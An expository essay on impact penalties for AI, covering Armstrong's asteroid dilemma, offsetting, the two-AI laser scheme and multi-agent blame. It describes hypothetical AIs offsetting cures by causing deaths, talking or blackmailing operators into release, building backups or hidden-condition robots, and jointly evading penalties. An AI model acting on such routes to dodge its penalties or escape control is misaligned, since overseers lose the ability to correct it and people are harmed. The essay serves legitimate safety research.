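# Getting high impact from low-impact AI: Armstrong's dilemma for impact penalties

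## Why a penalty on impact also blocks the good results

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI's score in proportion to how much the AI changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed it to limit the harm from a badly specified goal. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) describe how a very powerful AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or cure a woman's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Designers could try to list everything the AI must not do, but the list grows with the AI's power. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a safe goal defined by outcomes would need a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. An impact penalty seems to make the list unnecessary, because the AI would filter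 a few more messages or kill a few cancer cells and otherwise leave the world alone.

An impact penalty also discourages large changes that people want. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a simple example in an April 2015 blog post, *High impact from low impact*. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could destroy it if given the right coordinates, which an AI can work out. The AI gains points for correct coordinates and loses points for changing the world. Saving the planet is an enormous change, so the AI has reason to withhold the coordinates and let the asteroid hit.

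The penalty is working as designed in this story. It depends on the size of a change, not on whether people would welcome it. As Armstrong and his co-author Benjamin Levinstein put it, people want a low *negative* impact. But nobody can define the negative impacts ahead of time, so the two penalise every kind of impact.

### The penalised score

Armstrong and Levinstein wrote their paper in 2015 and posted it online in 2017. They give the AI the score

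U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R is the size of the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts against success. Armstrong and Levinstein put a ceiling on u and none on R. In Armstrong's earlier post *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), for example, u rises with each paperclip the AI makes, up to a thousand, and then stays flat. Without the ceiling, an AI could offset the penalty for any amount of disruption by making enough paperclips. With the ceiling, the gain from any plan is limited, while the penalty keeps growing with impact. Armstrong and Levinstein also want the AI to be able to get close to the ceiling without much difficulty, which turns out to be important.

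Measuring how much the AI has changed the world requires a baseline, an imagined course of events to compare with the actual one. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To define that world precisely, they send the start signal down a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal and leaving the AI off. The designers can make this chance as small as they like, because the probability of an event *given* that the AI is off does not depend on how likely the AI is to be off. They also seal the AI in a box that hides from the outside world whether the AI is running, so that any visible difference between the two cases comes from what the AI does rather than from the news that it exists.

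In the asteroid story, the baseline is a world in which the laser misses and the asteroid lands, so every life the AI saves is a departure from the baseline.

### Twenty billion questions

The departure is hard to measure because any act rearranges particles, and the rearrangements spread. It matters little if the US president's atoms end up slightly to the left of where they would have been, but a great deal if the AI escapes and kills everyone. Comparing exact descriptions of worlds doesn't help. Each description either includes a running AI or doesn't, so its world has probability zero either when the AI is run or when it isn't.

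Armstrong and Levinstein's main answer is to describe the world by a vast number of coarse facts, an approach they call "twenty billion questions". Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on all the chosen facts count as the same. Write V for one complete set of answers. The impact is then

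R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

The AI estimates how probable each possible set of answers is given that the AI is on and follows the plan, and how probable that same set is given that the AI is off. R is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all the sets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list contains only one question, whether the Shanghai exchange will publish closing prices in the week after the asteroid is due. With the AI off, the probability of a yes is 0.05. If the AI gives good coordinates, the probability is 0.95 and R is 0.9. If the AI stays silent, the probability is also 0.05 and R is zero.

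Measuring impact with probabilities avoids much of the problem posed by chaos in the world. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently partly because of it, and changes the result. Since the AI could not have predicted this, the probabilities barely change and the breakfast counts as low impact. The facts don't need careful definitions either. "The Shanghai closing numbers" can mean whatever comes down a certain wire. The measure is supposed to be safe because it covers so many facts that a plan for taking over the world would have to leave billions of unrelated ones as likely as before, all at once. The designers must leave out facts tied directly to the switch, such as the AI's own electricity use.

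The formula has two weaknesses that bear on the dilemma. First, this R has a ceiling after all, because a difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1. Saving the planet and seizing it may therefore both score close to 1. Second, the maximum reflects the gap for only one set of answers, so it can miss a large change spread across many sets. If a thousand sets of answers were equally likely with the AI off, and turning it on made a thousand quite different sets equally likely instead, no single gap would exceed 0.001, even though the future would be entirely different. Armstrong's 2012 version added the gaps together, which would detect this change, and the 2015 paper allows for "softer" versions of the maximum.

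The paper also sketches measures based on how much the news that the AI is on would alter the expected value of many different goals, on how much future evidence an ideal observer would need to detect that the AI had run, and on whether the overall spread of possible futures keeps its shape. All of them compare "on" with "off", and an AI that saved the Earth would stand out on any of them. (Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, two later measures, look instead at what the AI could still bring about.)

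### Turning the penalty down

Operators could start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI first does something useful, but this may not be safe. In *Reduced impact AI*, a post from about 2013 that uses a comet instead of the asteroid, Armstrong wrote that for most values of the weight the AI would either pursue its goal as if there were no penalty or be "a complicated way of doing nothing", and that what happens in between was unclear. The 2015 paper warns that the operators might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one with the next step.

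A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. The AI can do nothing, take a modest useful action, or take a drastic one.

| | u | R | U at μ = 1.4 | U at μ = 1.25 | U at μ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest act | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.025 | 0.05 |
| Drastic act | 1 | 0.8 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

When μ is 1.4, doing nothing scores best. At 1.25 the drastic act ties with doing nothing, while the modest act still scores below zero. Below 1.25 the drastic act scores best. The modest act starts to outscore doing nothing at 1.2, but the drastic act already scores higher than both, and lowering μ further widens the gap. The AI therefore switches straight from doing nothing to the drastic act. Lowering μ in smaller steps would not help, because no value of μ makes the AI choose the modest act.

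An act beats doing nothing once μ drops below its u divided by its R. That ratio is 1.2 for the modest act and 1.25 for the drastic one, so the drastic act becomes worthwhile first as μ falls. Because it also has the higher u, it still beats the modest act as μ falls further.

How bad this is depends on each act's u and R. If the drastic act had an R of 0.9, the AI would choose the modest act only for μ between 1.0 and 1.2, a range that operators changing μ in steps of 0.3 could skip. If instead the modest act had a u of 0.95, the AI would choose it for any μ from 1.9 down to about 0.17. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want u to have a ceiling that is easy to approach, because a drastic act can add little once a modest one gets close to that ceiling. But before changing μ, the operators would need to know these values for plans they have not thought of.

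Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, add that the operators might not notice when they had left the safe range, since the AI may foresee long-term effects that the operators do not. The reviewers call the problem open even for a designer who already has a correct impact measure. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, still name the choice of weight as a key difficulty. Their method raises the weight after each observed harm, which suits harms that people can survive and learn from.

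Armstrong and Levinstein have a stronger objection, and I think it is the one that really sinks the dial.

If people notice the AI's work at all, there may be no value of μ that makes the AI both safe and useful. News that the AI did something might spread and go on to affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole later development of AI. If the AI can predict this, every useful act has a large impact, and the only choices are a large impact or none. Armstrong's 2013 post describes a job that avoids this problem, in which the AI adds a few paperclips to a stream that passes through its room and that nobody counts carefully. Deflecting an asteroid would be far more noticeable. His 2012 post suggests running a million low-impact AIs, so that one more would hardly be news, but this doesn't help when the AI's task is itself enormous. The 2015 paper therefore looks for ways to allow a chosen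 effect rather than adjusting μ, either by exempting the effect from the penalty or by splitting the aiming of the laser between two AIs.

### The cancer cure and the death rate

An AI with an impact penalty could do something worse than refuse to help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described this possibility in *Low impact*, an article for the online encyclopedia Arbital. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that there is a sensible way to measure the distance between any two outcomes. The operators ask an AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, compared with what would have happened had it done nothing. The AI cures cancer, so fewer people die each year than in that baseline. Because this difference counts as impact, the AI causes enough other deaths to bring the annual number back up to the baseline.

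This is called offsetting. The AI does what it is rewarded for and then cancels the consequences. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) produced it in a toy simulation in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. A vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the AI earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline, where the AI does nothing from the start, the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as impact. The AI takes the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. An AI that had deflected an asteroid would have a similar reason to cause the destruction it had just prevented.

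Yudkowsky raised a related objection in a comment on Armstrong's 2012 post. An AI with a large penalty on any departure from the baseline might use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and return the world to its expected course. A penalty meant to limit the AI's impact would then give it a reason to acquire a great deal of power. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an extremely powerful AI could set their coarse facts to whatever values it liked. They hope the measure stops the AI before it begins any sweeping change.

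A ban on all offsetting would also block some good behaviour. Naiff and Goel mention a robot that opens a door on its way to fetch groceries. People want it to close the door again. The impact measure treats closing the door and restoring the death rate as the same operation. The difference is that people wanted the lower death rate but not the open door.

Yudkowsky's article centers on this difference between allowed consequences and side effects. His example is an AI with the task of painting all cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, and the AI should not blur their eyesight to prevent that. Exempting everything that follows from the finished task would allow people to notice, but it would also allow paint made of pink nanomachines that go on copying themselves after the cars are done. The obvious way to distinguish the two consequences is that people are fine with the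 first and not with the second, but specifying that means specifying human values, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

Yudkowsky considers a rule that doesn't rely on values, in which the AI would perhaps allow the typical consequences of a task and avoid unusual ones. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead to people seeing a pink car, and only a few lead to self-copying machines. His counterexample is an AI that has to shut down a nuclear plant. People want it to err on the side of releasing less radioactivity than is typical. He leaves open whether a better rule exists.

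It may also be hard to keep values out of the measure itself. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that finds its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, enough to shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the vase experiment, told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that a useful impact measure probably cannot be independent of what humans want. That weakens the original promise, but knowing roughly which changes matter could still take much less information than knowing everything people value.

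Yudkowsky's own fallback relies on the same thought, that a given task may have only a few good consequences to permit. Once the operators have allowed for people noticing that they are healthy, and for more people being alive and using resources, the AI can minimise everything else. The measure could also serve as an alarm. The AI would list the large effects of its plan in order of size, and people would decide which ones to approve. With the asteroid, "the Earth survives" would be at or near the top of the list, and people could approve it quickly.

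The less obvious entries are the difficulty. In the *Low impact* discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant proposes that the AI learn to predict which changes people would call problematic, and treat any big change as possibly important. Another replies that ten checkers who can each do four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day get through 440 items. If the AI has noticed the catastrophic effect but ranked it thousandth, nobody checks it before the plan goes ahead.

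## Three ways to let a chosen large effect through

People usually know which good effect they want from an AI, so Armstrong and Levinstein exempt that effect from the penalty and keep the penalty on everything else. The exemption can cover the AI's message, a result that people announce afterwards, or the joint result of a job that two AIs share, which neither AI counts as its own impact.

### Exempting the message

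Call the AI's message O. With O exempt, the penalty becomes

R = max |P(V | on, O) − P(V | off, O)|

where V is again one complete set of answers to the coarse questions about the world. The AI now compares a world in which it is on and sends O with a world in which it is off and the same O goes out anyway. Something other than the AI must therefore be able to send O, so Armstrong and Levinstein add a backup device that emits a random message when the AI is off.

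Suppose O is the correct pair of coordinates for the laser. The backup device could produce the same pair by luck, and the Earth would survive then too. Since the Earth survives in both cases, the AI incurs no penalty for saving it. The AI would still incur a large penalty for copying itself onto other computers, because the backup device would not have done that.

The message remains dangerous. A text that talks the operators into releasing the AI would work just as well if the random device had typed it, so the comparison leaves out this harm as well as the rescue. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, discuss how an Oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, might get its users to free it by pretending to be benevolent, blackmailing or bribing them, or giving answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. They also mention informal experiments in which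 one person played the Oracle and another the supervisor, and the Oracle players got out surprisingly often.

One remedy is to restrict the message. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a "low-bandwidth" Oracle that can only choose from a list of answers its designers believe to be safe, or send messages too short to do damage. Two coordinates are a very short message, so the exemption may be good enough for aiming a laser, but it is much less reassuring for a cancer cure that takes a hundred pages to describe. Armstrong wrote that a special output channel "feels like cheating".

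### Counting only the cases where people announce success

If the box normally stays silent, any coherent message from it shows that the AI was on. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore consider having a substitute in the box supply a message when the AI is off. The substitute could be a human, a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages. The penalty would then push the AI to imitate the substitute perfectly, which makes it safe but no more useful than a chatbot. They avoid this problem by exempting a result, rather than the message, from the penalty.

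In their example, the AI gives stock market advice. If its owners are ten times richer after a year, they announce that the advice was good. Call this announcement A. The penalty compares only the cases where A happens:

R = max |P(V | on, A) − P(V | off, A)|

To set the chance of success without the AI, they imagine a list of a thousand stocks. The AI recommends one, or a random device picks one if the AI is off. The owners announce A if that stock outperforms all the others, so P(A | off) is 1/1,000.

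Suppose the AI picks the winner 60% of the time (an invented number). The original penalty would count the jump from 0.001 to 0.6 as impact. The new penalty compares owners who got rich through the AI's advice with those who got rich by luck. Both groups buy much the same houses and pay much the same taxes, so R is close to zero.

Now suppose the AI picks a mediocre stock and ruins the other 999 companies. R is close to 1, because the other companies have almost always all collapsed under the AI's plan, but almost never when a random pick wins. The AI can make an ordinary kind of success likely, but it incurs a large penalty for an extraordinary kind. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump".

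They warn against making A the AI's goal, since what people announce is only loosely connected to what they want. An AI with that goal might force someone to make the announcement. In this scheme, A only has to be a good sign of success in a world without the AI, and the penalty keeps the world with the AI close to that one.

They also don't want P(A | off) to be too low. Suppose A is the announcement that somebody has cured cancer within a week. Without the AI, most of the rare worlds with such an announcement would involve a mistake or a fraud, so the AI would incur no penalty for producing another mistake or fraud.

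The formula also fails to cover cases where the announcement never comes. A plan that usually ended in disaster before anyone could make the announcement might leave P(V | on, A) unchanged, so the designers would need a separate comparison for those cases.

Armstrong later applied the idea to an asteroid that might miss the Earth anyway. In the comments on *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, he discusses a rule that lets the probability of an event change by a factor of up to 100, which he concedes is far too loose for events like nuclear war. He suggests lowering the limit to about two and exempting the deflection. A week later, someone either announces that the asteroid missed or doesn't, and the limit applies to the probabilities of all other events given that announcement.

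### Alice and Bob aim the laser

The best-known proposal, conditional low impact, comes from Armstrong's blog post of 17 April 2015. One AI, Alice, supplies the x-coordinate for the laser, and another, Bob, supplies the y-coordinate. Each has a low impact, judged only in the cases where the other is off.

To follow Alice's reasoning, suppose the laser has 1,000 possible settings in each direction and only one pair of settings hits the asteroid. If an AI is off, the laser receives a random number in place of that AI's coordinate.

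1. Alice's score is a fixed constant whenever Bob is on. Nothing she does in those cases gains or loses her anything, so she considers only the cases where Bob is off.
2. In those cases the y-coordinate is random, and the laser almost certainly misses whatever she does. The correct x raises the chance of a hit from one in a million to one in a thousand.
3. As in the earlier Shanghai example, a hit raises the probability of closing prices by 0.9, so her R is about 0.0009.
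4. The correct x earns full marks for the task and costs almost nothing, so she gives it.

Bob reasons the same way about y. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser receives both correct numbers and destroys the asteroid. But if Alice escaped from her box or hid something dangerous in her coordinate, the harm would usually occur even with Bob off, so her impact penalty would include it.

One commenter on Armstrong's post thought it would be simpler to ask Alice for x and not mention Bob. But an AI with an ordinary impact penalty would expect the operators to get y from somewhere, and would withhold x to avoid saving the planet. The same commenter pointed out that people might get the right y through some other channel even with Bob off. This matters because if there were a 10% chance that astronomers would work out y themselves, Alice's R would rise to about 0.09.

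The operators might also restart Bob. In discussing their baseline, Armstrong and Levinstein note that people whose AI fails to start will probably try again. If the operators could restart Bob before the asteroid arrived, Alice's x would again help save the planet in the cases she counts, so the scheme works best when there is time for only one attempt.

### How Alice can ignore Bob without a false belief

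Alice can know that Bob is almost certainly on. Armstrong wanted to avoid false beliefs partly because they might not be stable, as he explains in *Utility vs Probability*, a post about changing an AI's score instead of its beliefs.

Suppose Alice is choosing between two acts, a and b, neither of which affects whether Bob is on. Let p be the probability that Bob is off. Let D(off) be the amount by which a outscores b if Bob is off, and D(on) the amount by which it does so if he is on. The expected advantage of a over b is

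p·D(off) + (1 − p)·D(on)

and Alice chooses a if this is positive. Now suppose the designers want her to act as though the odds of Bob being on were twice as high. With the altered probabilities, the advantage is

[p·D(off) + 2(1 − p)·D(on)] / [p + 2(1 − p)]

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is positive and the same for every act, so it never changes which act is better.

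The designers could instead leave her probabilities unchanged and double her score whenever Bob is on. This doubles D(on), so the advantage becomes p·D(off) + 2(1 − p)·D(on). That is the numerator of the fraction, so she makes the same choices under either method.

The same argument works for any multiplier. As the multiplier shrinks towards zero, Alice acts as though Bob were less and less likely to be on. At zero, her score no longer varies when he is on, so only p·D(off) remains. Its sign is the same for any p above zero.

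In the table, μ is 2 and R for an escape is 0.9. Alice gets u = 1 for the correct x, and her score is 0 whenever Bob is on.

| Alice's act | Score if Bob is off | Expected score, P(Bob off) = 0.5 | Expected score, P(Bob off) = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the correct x | 0.998 | 0.499 | 0.000998 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the correct x and escape | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.0008 |

Lowering the probability from 0.5 to 0.001 shrinks every expected score by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. If Alice counted all cases, the correct x would almost certainly save the planet. Her R would be about 0.9 and her score about −0.8, so she would do nothing.

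In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove a general version, which they call "effective disbelief". They compare it to betting on a coin. An agent certain of tails will bet on tails at any odds, and so will an agent that is unsure of the outcome but gets the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads.

The main example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. If it simply maximises its reward, it gives everyone a wristband so it can serve more drinks. Humans check the ID of one person in a hundred. If the robot's reward counts only in those cases, it gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults, even though it knows 99% of them won't be checked.

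The proof requires an event that the AI cannot make more or less likely, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call "unriggable". If Alice could affect whether Bob was on, the constant would matter. With the constant at 0, she would prefer Bob to be off, because she could then score 0.998. With the constant at 5, she would prefer him to be on. Setting it to 0.998 would balance the two, but the designers would need Alice's probability estimates to find that number. Another event could also upset the balance, as Armstrong points out in *Utility vs Probability*. In his example, an AI with no preference between heads and tails gains one when someone it dislikes bets on the coin flip.

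Armstrong's physical design tries to keep the AI from influencing the event. Bob switches on only if he receives a particular 100-digit binary code, which the operators send through a noisy gas, like the start signal in the baseline. Very occasionally, the gas molecules replace the code with random digits by chance, which Armstrong calls a thermodynamic miracle. Alice's score varies only when this happens. The random digits have a 1 in 2^100 chance of matching Bob's code, so she acts as though he is almost certainly off.

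If Alice later sees Bob working, one possibility still counts, the "false thermodynamic miracle" in which the gas erased the code and replaced it with exactly the same code. Alice then acts as though this happened, so she assumes Bob is on and has a reason to withhold her coordinate, x. She therefore has to give it before she can find out whether Bob is on.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a different failure for a pair of robots that each count only the cases where the other is off. Each robot can see the other moving, so it has to come up with complicated explanations for what it sees, and its behaviour becomes undefined. The scheme is meant for AIs that calculate numbers in sealed boxes.

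### Splitting a yes/no answer

Most tasks don't divide as neatly as a laser's two coordinates do. A commenter called jimrandomh found a way to split the answer to any yes/no question, Q. The designers choose a second, unimportant yes/no question, H, that the AIs can answer reliably but people can't, and whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no.

Alice outputs Q xor H, which is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Bob outputs H. Each AI acts as though the other's output were a coin flip. The operators combine the outputs with another xor, which cancels H and leaves Q. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

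| Q | H | Alice's output (Q xor H) | Bob's output (H) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If Alice outputs 1, either Q is yes and H is no, or the reverse. Since H is equally likely to be yes or no whatever the answer to Q, her output is no evidence about Q. Someone who thought Q was 90% likely to be yes should still think so after seeing it. Bob's output is no evidence either, because H is independent of Q. The one-time pad in cryptography uses the same method to hide a message with a random key.

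People must not be able to answer H. Otherwise they could work out Q from Alice's output alone, and she would have to count the consequences. A longer answer would need a new H for each binary digit. Armstrong called this an "interesting generalisation" and said the next step was to allow the AI more interaction with the world. The xor trick doesn't help with that, since it splits information, not actions.

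### Objections to the two-AI scheme

Another commenter sarcastically congratulated Armstrong on having outsmarted an AI, arguing that it would surely suspect a trick and give the wrong coordinate. A further comment added that an AI that couldn't trust what people told it might kill them all to be sure that nobody could ever trick it into having a large impact. Armstrong replied by pointing to his work on utility scaling and false miracles. Alice can read and believe the whole plan, and the correct x will still have the highest expected score.

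That answer raised the question of why designers need two AIs if they can make an AI act as though anything they like were true. Armstrong replied that he wanted to avoid defining hard concepts. "Deflect the asteroid without undue impact" is hard to define. Low impact seems easier to define, and a simulated false belief much easier, so he combined those two.

This is a good reason to combine a penalty with a simulated belief, but it doesn't explain why the design uses two AIs. One AI could give both coordinates and count only the cases where the laser fails to fire. Armstrong and O'Rourke later designed a single AI along similar lines, the counterfactual Oracle. Occasionally a device hides the Oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system later checks it against what happened. The Oracle earns a reward only for these hidden answers, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.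 *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram of causes and effects, in which the Oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

The second AI adds a check on the answer's content. In the cases Alice counts, people still receive her coordinate and the laser still uses it, so she is penalized for any harm the coordinate does by itself. The counterfactual Oracle has no reason to write a harmful answer, but it wouldn't be penalized if its answer happened to be harmful.

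Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the goal of giving a "correct" coordinate in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If the designers have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can ask a safe mathematical Oracle to solve it. If they leave the AI to work out the physics, a "correct" coordinate might be one that affects the world in a way they never intended. Another commenter replied that the asteroid was only an illustration, but the difficulty applies to other tasks too. It is worse in Alice's case because the laser misses in the cases she counts, so the designers can't define the correct x as the one that destroys the asteroid. They need a model or a later measurement of where the asteroid was. Her penalty would apply to an unintended effect only if the effect also occurred with Bob off.

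The most damaging objection concerns the world in which Alice measures her impact. In that world, Bob is off, the laser misses and the asteroid hits. Any harm she would have caused after that never happens, so it adds nothing to her R. A commenter imagined an AI starting a Ponzi scheme to buy more computing hardware. To keep its impact low, it would recruit only people who were going to save the money anyway and wouldn't want it back before the asteroid arrived. In the world where the AI measures its impact, the asteroid hits before anyone discovers the fraud. In the actual world, the asteroid doesn't hit, and the investors want their money back after the AI has spent it on hardware.

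Armstrong and O'Rourke produced a mild version of this mismatch in an experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, where publishing a prediction changed the profit. A company on course to make 6 would make 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published predictions stayed above zero, because it was predicting what profits would have been if nobody had seen the predictions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* likewise concludes that a counterfactual Oracle's safety depends on exactly which imagined case its designers choose, and that the cases they have some idea how to implement are less safe than certain others.

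The objection is weak for the laser itself, because Alice can't start a Ponzi scheme if all she can do is send a number from 1 to 1,000. It becomes serious for any task that needs a longer answer or more freedom to act. Exempting an announced success handles the objection better, since it compares a world where the AI deflected the asteroid with one where the asteroid missed by luck, and both worlds have a future in which a fraud can come to light. But this works only if a lucky miss is reasonably likely, and people need the laser most when a lucky miss is unlikely.

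More freedom would also let Alice build machines to act for her. In *high impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong calls it a critical flaw that she could build a robot that is safe only while Bob is off.

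## When harmless parts add up to harm

The laser scheme works because neither AI's penalty includes the effect the two have together. People want that effect left out when it stops an asteroid, but not in most other cases. One known problem that Armstrong and Levinstein list for their approach is that several AIs could together have a large impact even though none does alone. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, extends the worry to alignment in general, arguing that AIs which each do what people intend can still cause harm collectively.

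### The backup problem

Yudkowsky's Arbital article describes one way this could happen, and credits Armstrong with noticing it first. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, share a task, and if either fails to do its part, the other takes over the whole job. Each measures its impact against what would happen if it did nothing. If Alice did nothing, Bob would do almost the same work she had planned, so she concludes that her work changes almost nothing. Bob concludes the same about his, so both incur little or no penalty, however much they change the world together.

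This would even get the asteroid deflected. The operators could build two AIs that each know both coordinates, and each would give them freely because the other would have done so anyway. But the same reasoning applies to everything else the pair might do. If Bob would take over the power grid in Alice's absence, Alice can take it over without a penalty.

Yudkowsky adds a version of the problem that begins with a single AI, which builds a backup of itself in the first round. The two then carry out the same steps the AI would have taken alone, so the backup doesn't count as extra impact. In the second round there are two AIs, each of which regards its own impact as minimal. Yudkowsky hopes that other safety measures would catch this. Designers could make the first-round AI account for how the backup will affect its later impact. But an AI that tries to keep its impact low across many tasks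 has new reasons to meddle. It might quietly set up a weather-control system so that its later actions disturb the weather less, or influence its programmers to give it less impactful tasks.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. They cite *Utility vs Probability* for the method, so this is the device from the laser scheme, which makes Alice count only the cases where Bob is off. In those cases nobody takes over if she stops, so the whole effect depends on her work and she is penalised for all of it.

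They acknowledge that this patch addresses one problem and doesn't prove that there are no others. They warn that repeated patching stops when people can't think of any more reasons why an idea is unsafe, which doesn't mean the idea is safe.

### Substitutes and complements

The two cases differ in whether the AIs can replace each other, which is why the same device lets a joint effect through in the laser scheme and blocks one here. The table below is an inference from the definitions, with invented numbers, and does not come from Armstrong and Levinstein. In every row, the AIs together produce an effect with an R of 0.9.

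| How the AIs produce the effect | Alice's R if the others are on | Alice's R if the others are off |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two AIs is enough (substitutes) | 0 | 0.9 |
| It takes both AIs (complements) | 0.9 | 0 |
| It takes any two of three AIs | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary penalty uses the middle column, and the patched penalty uses the right-hand column. With substitutes, as in the backup problem, the patch fully penalizes Alice for something that would otherwise go unpenalized. With complements, as with the laser, it removes a penalty she would otherwise receive.

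Harmful effects can also require two AIs. If Alice releases one chemical and Bob another, and only the mixture is poisonous, the patch penalizes neither of them for the poison. Nothing that happens while Bob is on affects Alice's score, so she has no reason to seek out such a combination or to avoid it. The patch therefore makes deliberate collusion unlikely but does nothing to prevent accidents.

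Designers could calculate both penalties and apply the larger one to Alice. That would cover both substitutes and complements, but her penalty for saving the planet would then be 0.9, and she would withhold her coordinate again. It would also miss an effect that requires any two of three AIs. If the other two are on, they produce the effect without Alice, and if both are off, she can't produce it alone. She makes a difference only when exactly one of them is on. With twenty other AIs, designers would have to check more than a million combinations of on and off.

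Researchers run into the same cases when they try to assign blame for accidents involving AI agents. In *Audita*, a system for auditing groups of agents and robots, Du and Chen (2026) consider an accident that either of two commands would have caused on its own. If we test the commands by removing one at a time, we find neither responsible, because the accident still happens. Du and Chen instead look for the smallest set of commands whose removal would have prevented the accident. That set contains both commands, so each gets a responsibility of one half.

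In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) examines a failure that happens only when two steps by a single agent both go wrong. If each step is tested while the other stays bad, each looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about twice the real total. If the agent also redoes the other step, each looks irrelevant. Shah uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that adds contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. In a simulation with a known answer, the two responsible steps received Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an unrelated third step received about zero.

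The Shapley value would penalize Alice by 0.45 for an effect whether the AIs are substitutes or complements, and by 0.3 when any two of three AIs can produce it. It covers all three cases, but it gives the same penalty for a rescue as for a disaster. At the earlier example's μ of 2, giving the correct x would earn Alice 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1, so she would give it after all. She would also contribute to a catastrophe if she faced the same penalty and her part earned the full reward of 1. Each AI's share also shrinks as the group grows, so if an effect took ten AIs, each would be penalized by only 0.09.

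*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) turns this kind of blame into a working penalty for robots that do little or no harm alone. One warehouse robot can carry a large shelf down a narrow corridor without causing a problem, but several at once block the way for people. Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates the penalty for their joint behaviour and divides it among them. A robot's share depends on how much lower the penalty could have been if that robot alone had been different in some relevant way, such as carrying a smaller shelf. Every robot also starts with the same fixed amount of blame, so when no single robot could have lowered the penalty, they share it evenly rather than all escaping it. The robots then plan again, giving their tasks priority over reducing the penalty.

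The method reduced side effects in simulations of a warehouse, a kitchen and a seabed with coral. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tried it on two real wheeled robots, in a layout where some side effects were unavoidable. When the robots planned only for their tasks, they encountered side effects in about 40% of states. A standard method, which penalizes each robot according to how much its own behaviour changes the joint penalty, reduced this only to 39%, while the new method reduced it to 10%.

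This is good evidence that splitting a joint penalty can work, but the monitor already had a model of which joint effects were bad and how bad they were. Armstrong assumes that nobody can write down such a model. If the monitor used a general impact measure instead, it would also penalize saving the Earth and divide up that penalty in the same way.

### A robot with a hidden condition

The laser scheme has a different problem once Alice can build things. She wants the laser to receive the correct x and wants a low impact, both judged as if Bob were off. She could build a robot that supplies x if Bob is off and does something else if he is on. The robot would meet both conditions no matter what that other action is, and because Bob is in fact on, it would take that action.

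Armstrong saw some hope here because, if Bob were off, the robot would have to be safe in situations Alice couldn't foresee, so she would probably make it generally cautious. A robot that behaved the same way whether Bob was on or off would then probably be safe. To enforce this, Armstrong suggested imagining a superintelligent observer who reads Alice's output and knows she is assuming some event but not which one. If the observer could work out that the event was Bob being off, Alice would lose points.

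He then posed the problem more generally. An AI behaves well given that some event happens, and the designers want it to keep behaving well if the event doesn't happen, but nobody can define "well". His example of such an event was the death of the US president on 1 April, which is too public for designers to hide behind a noisy wire. He considered six repairs and found that all of them failed.

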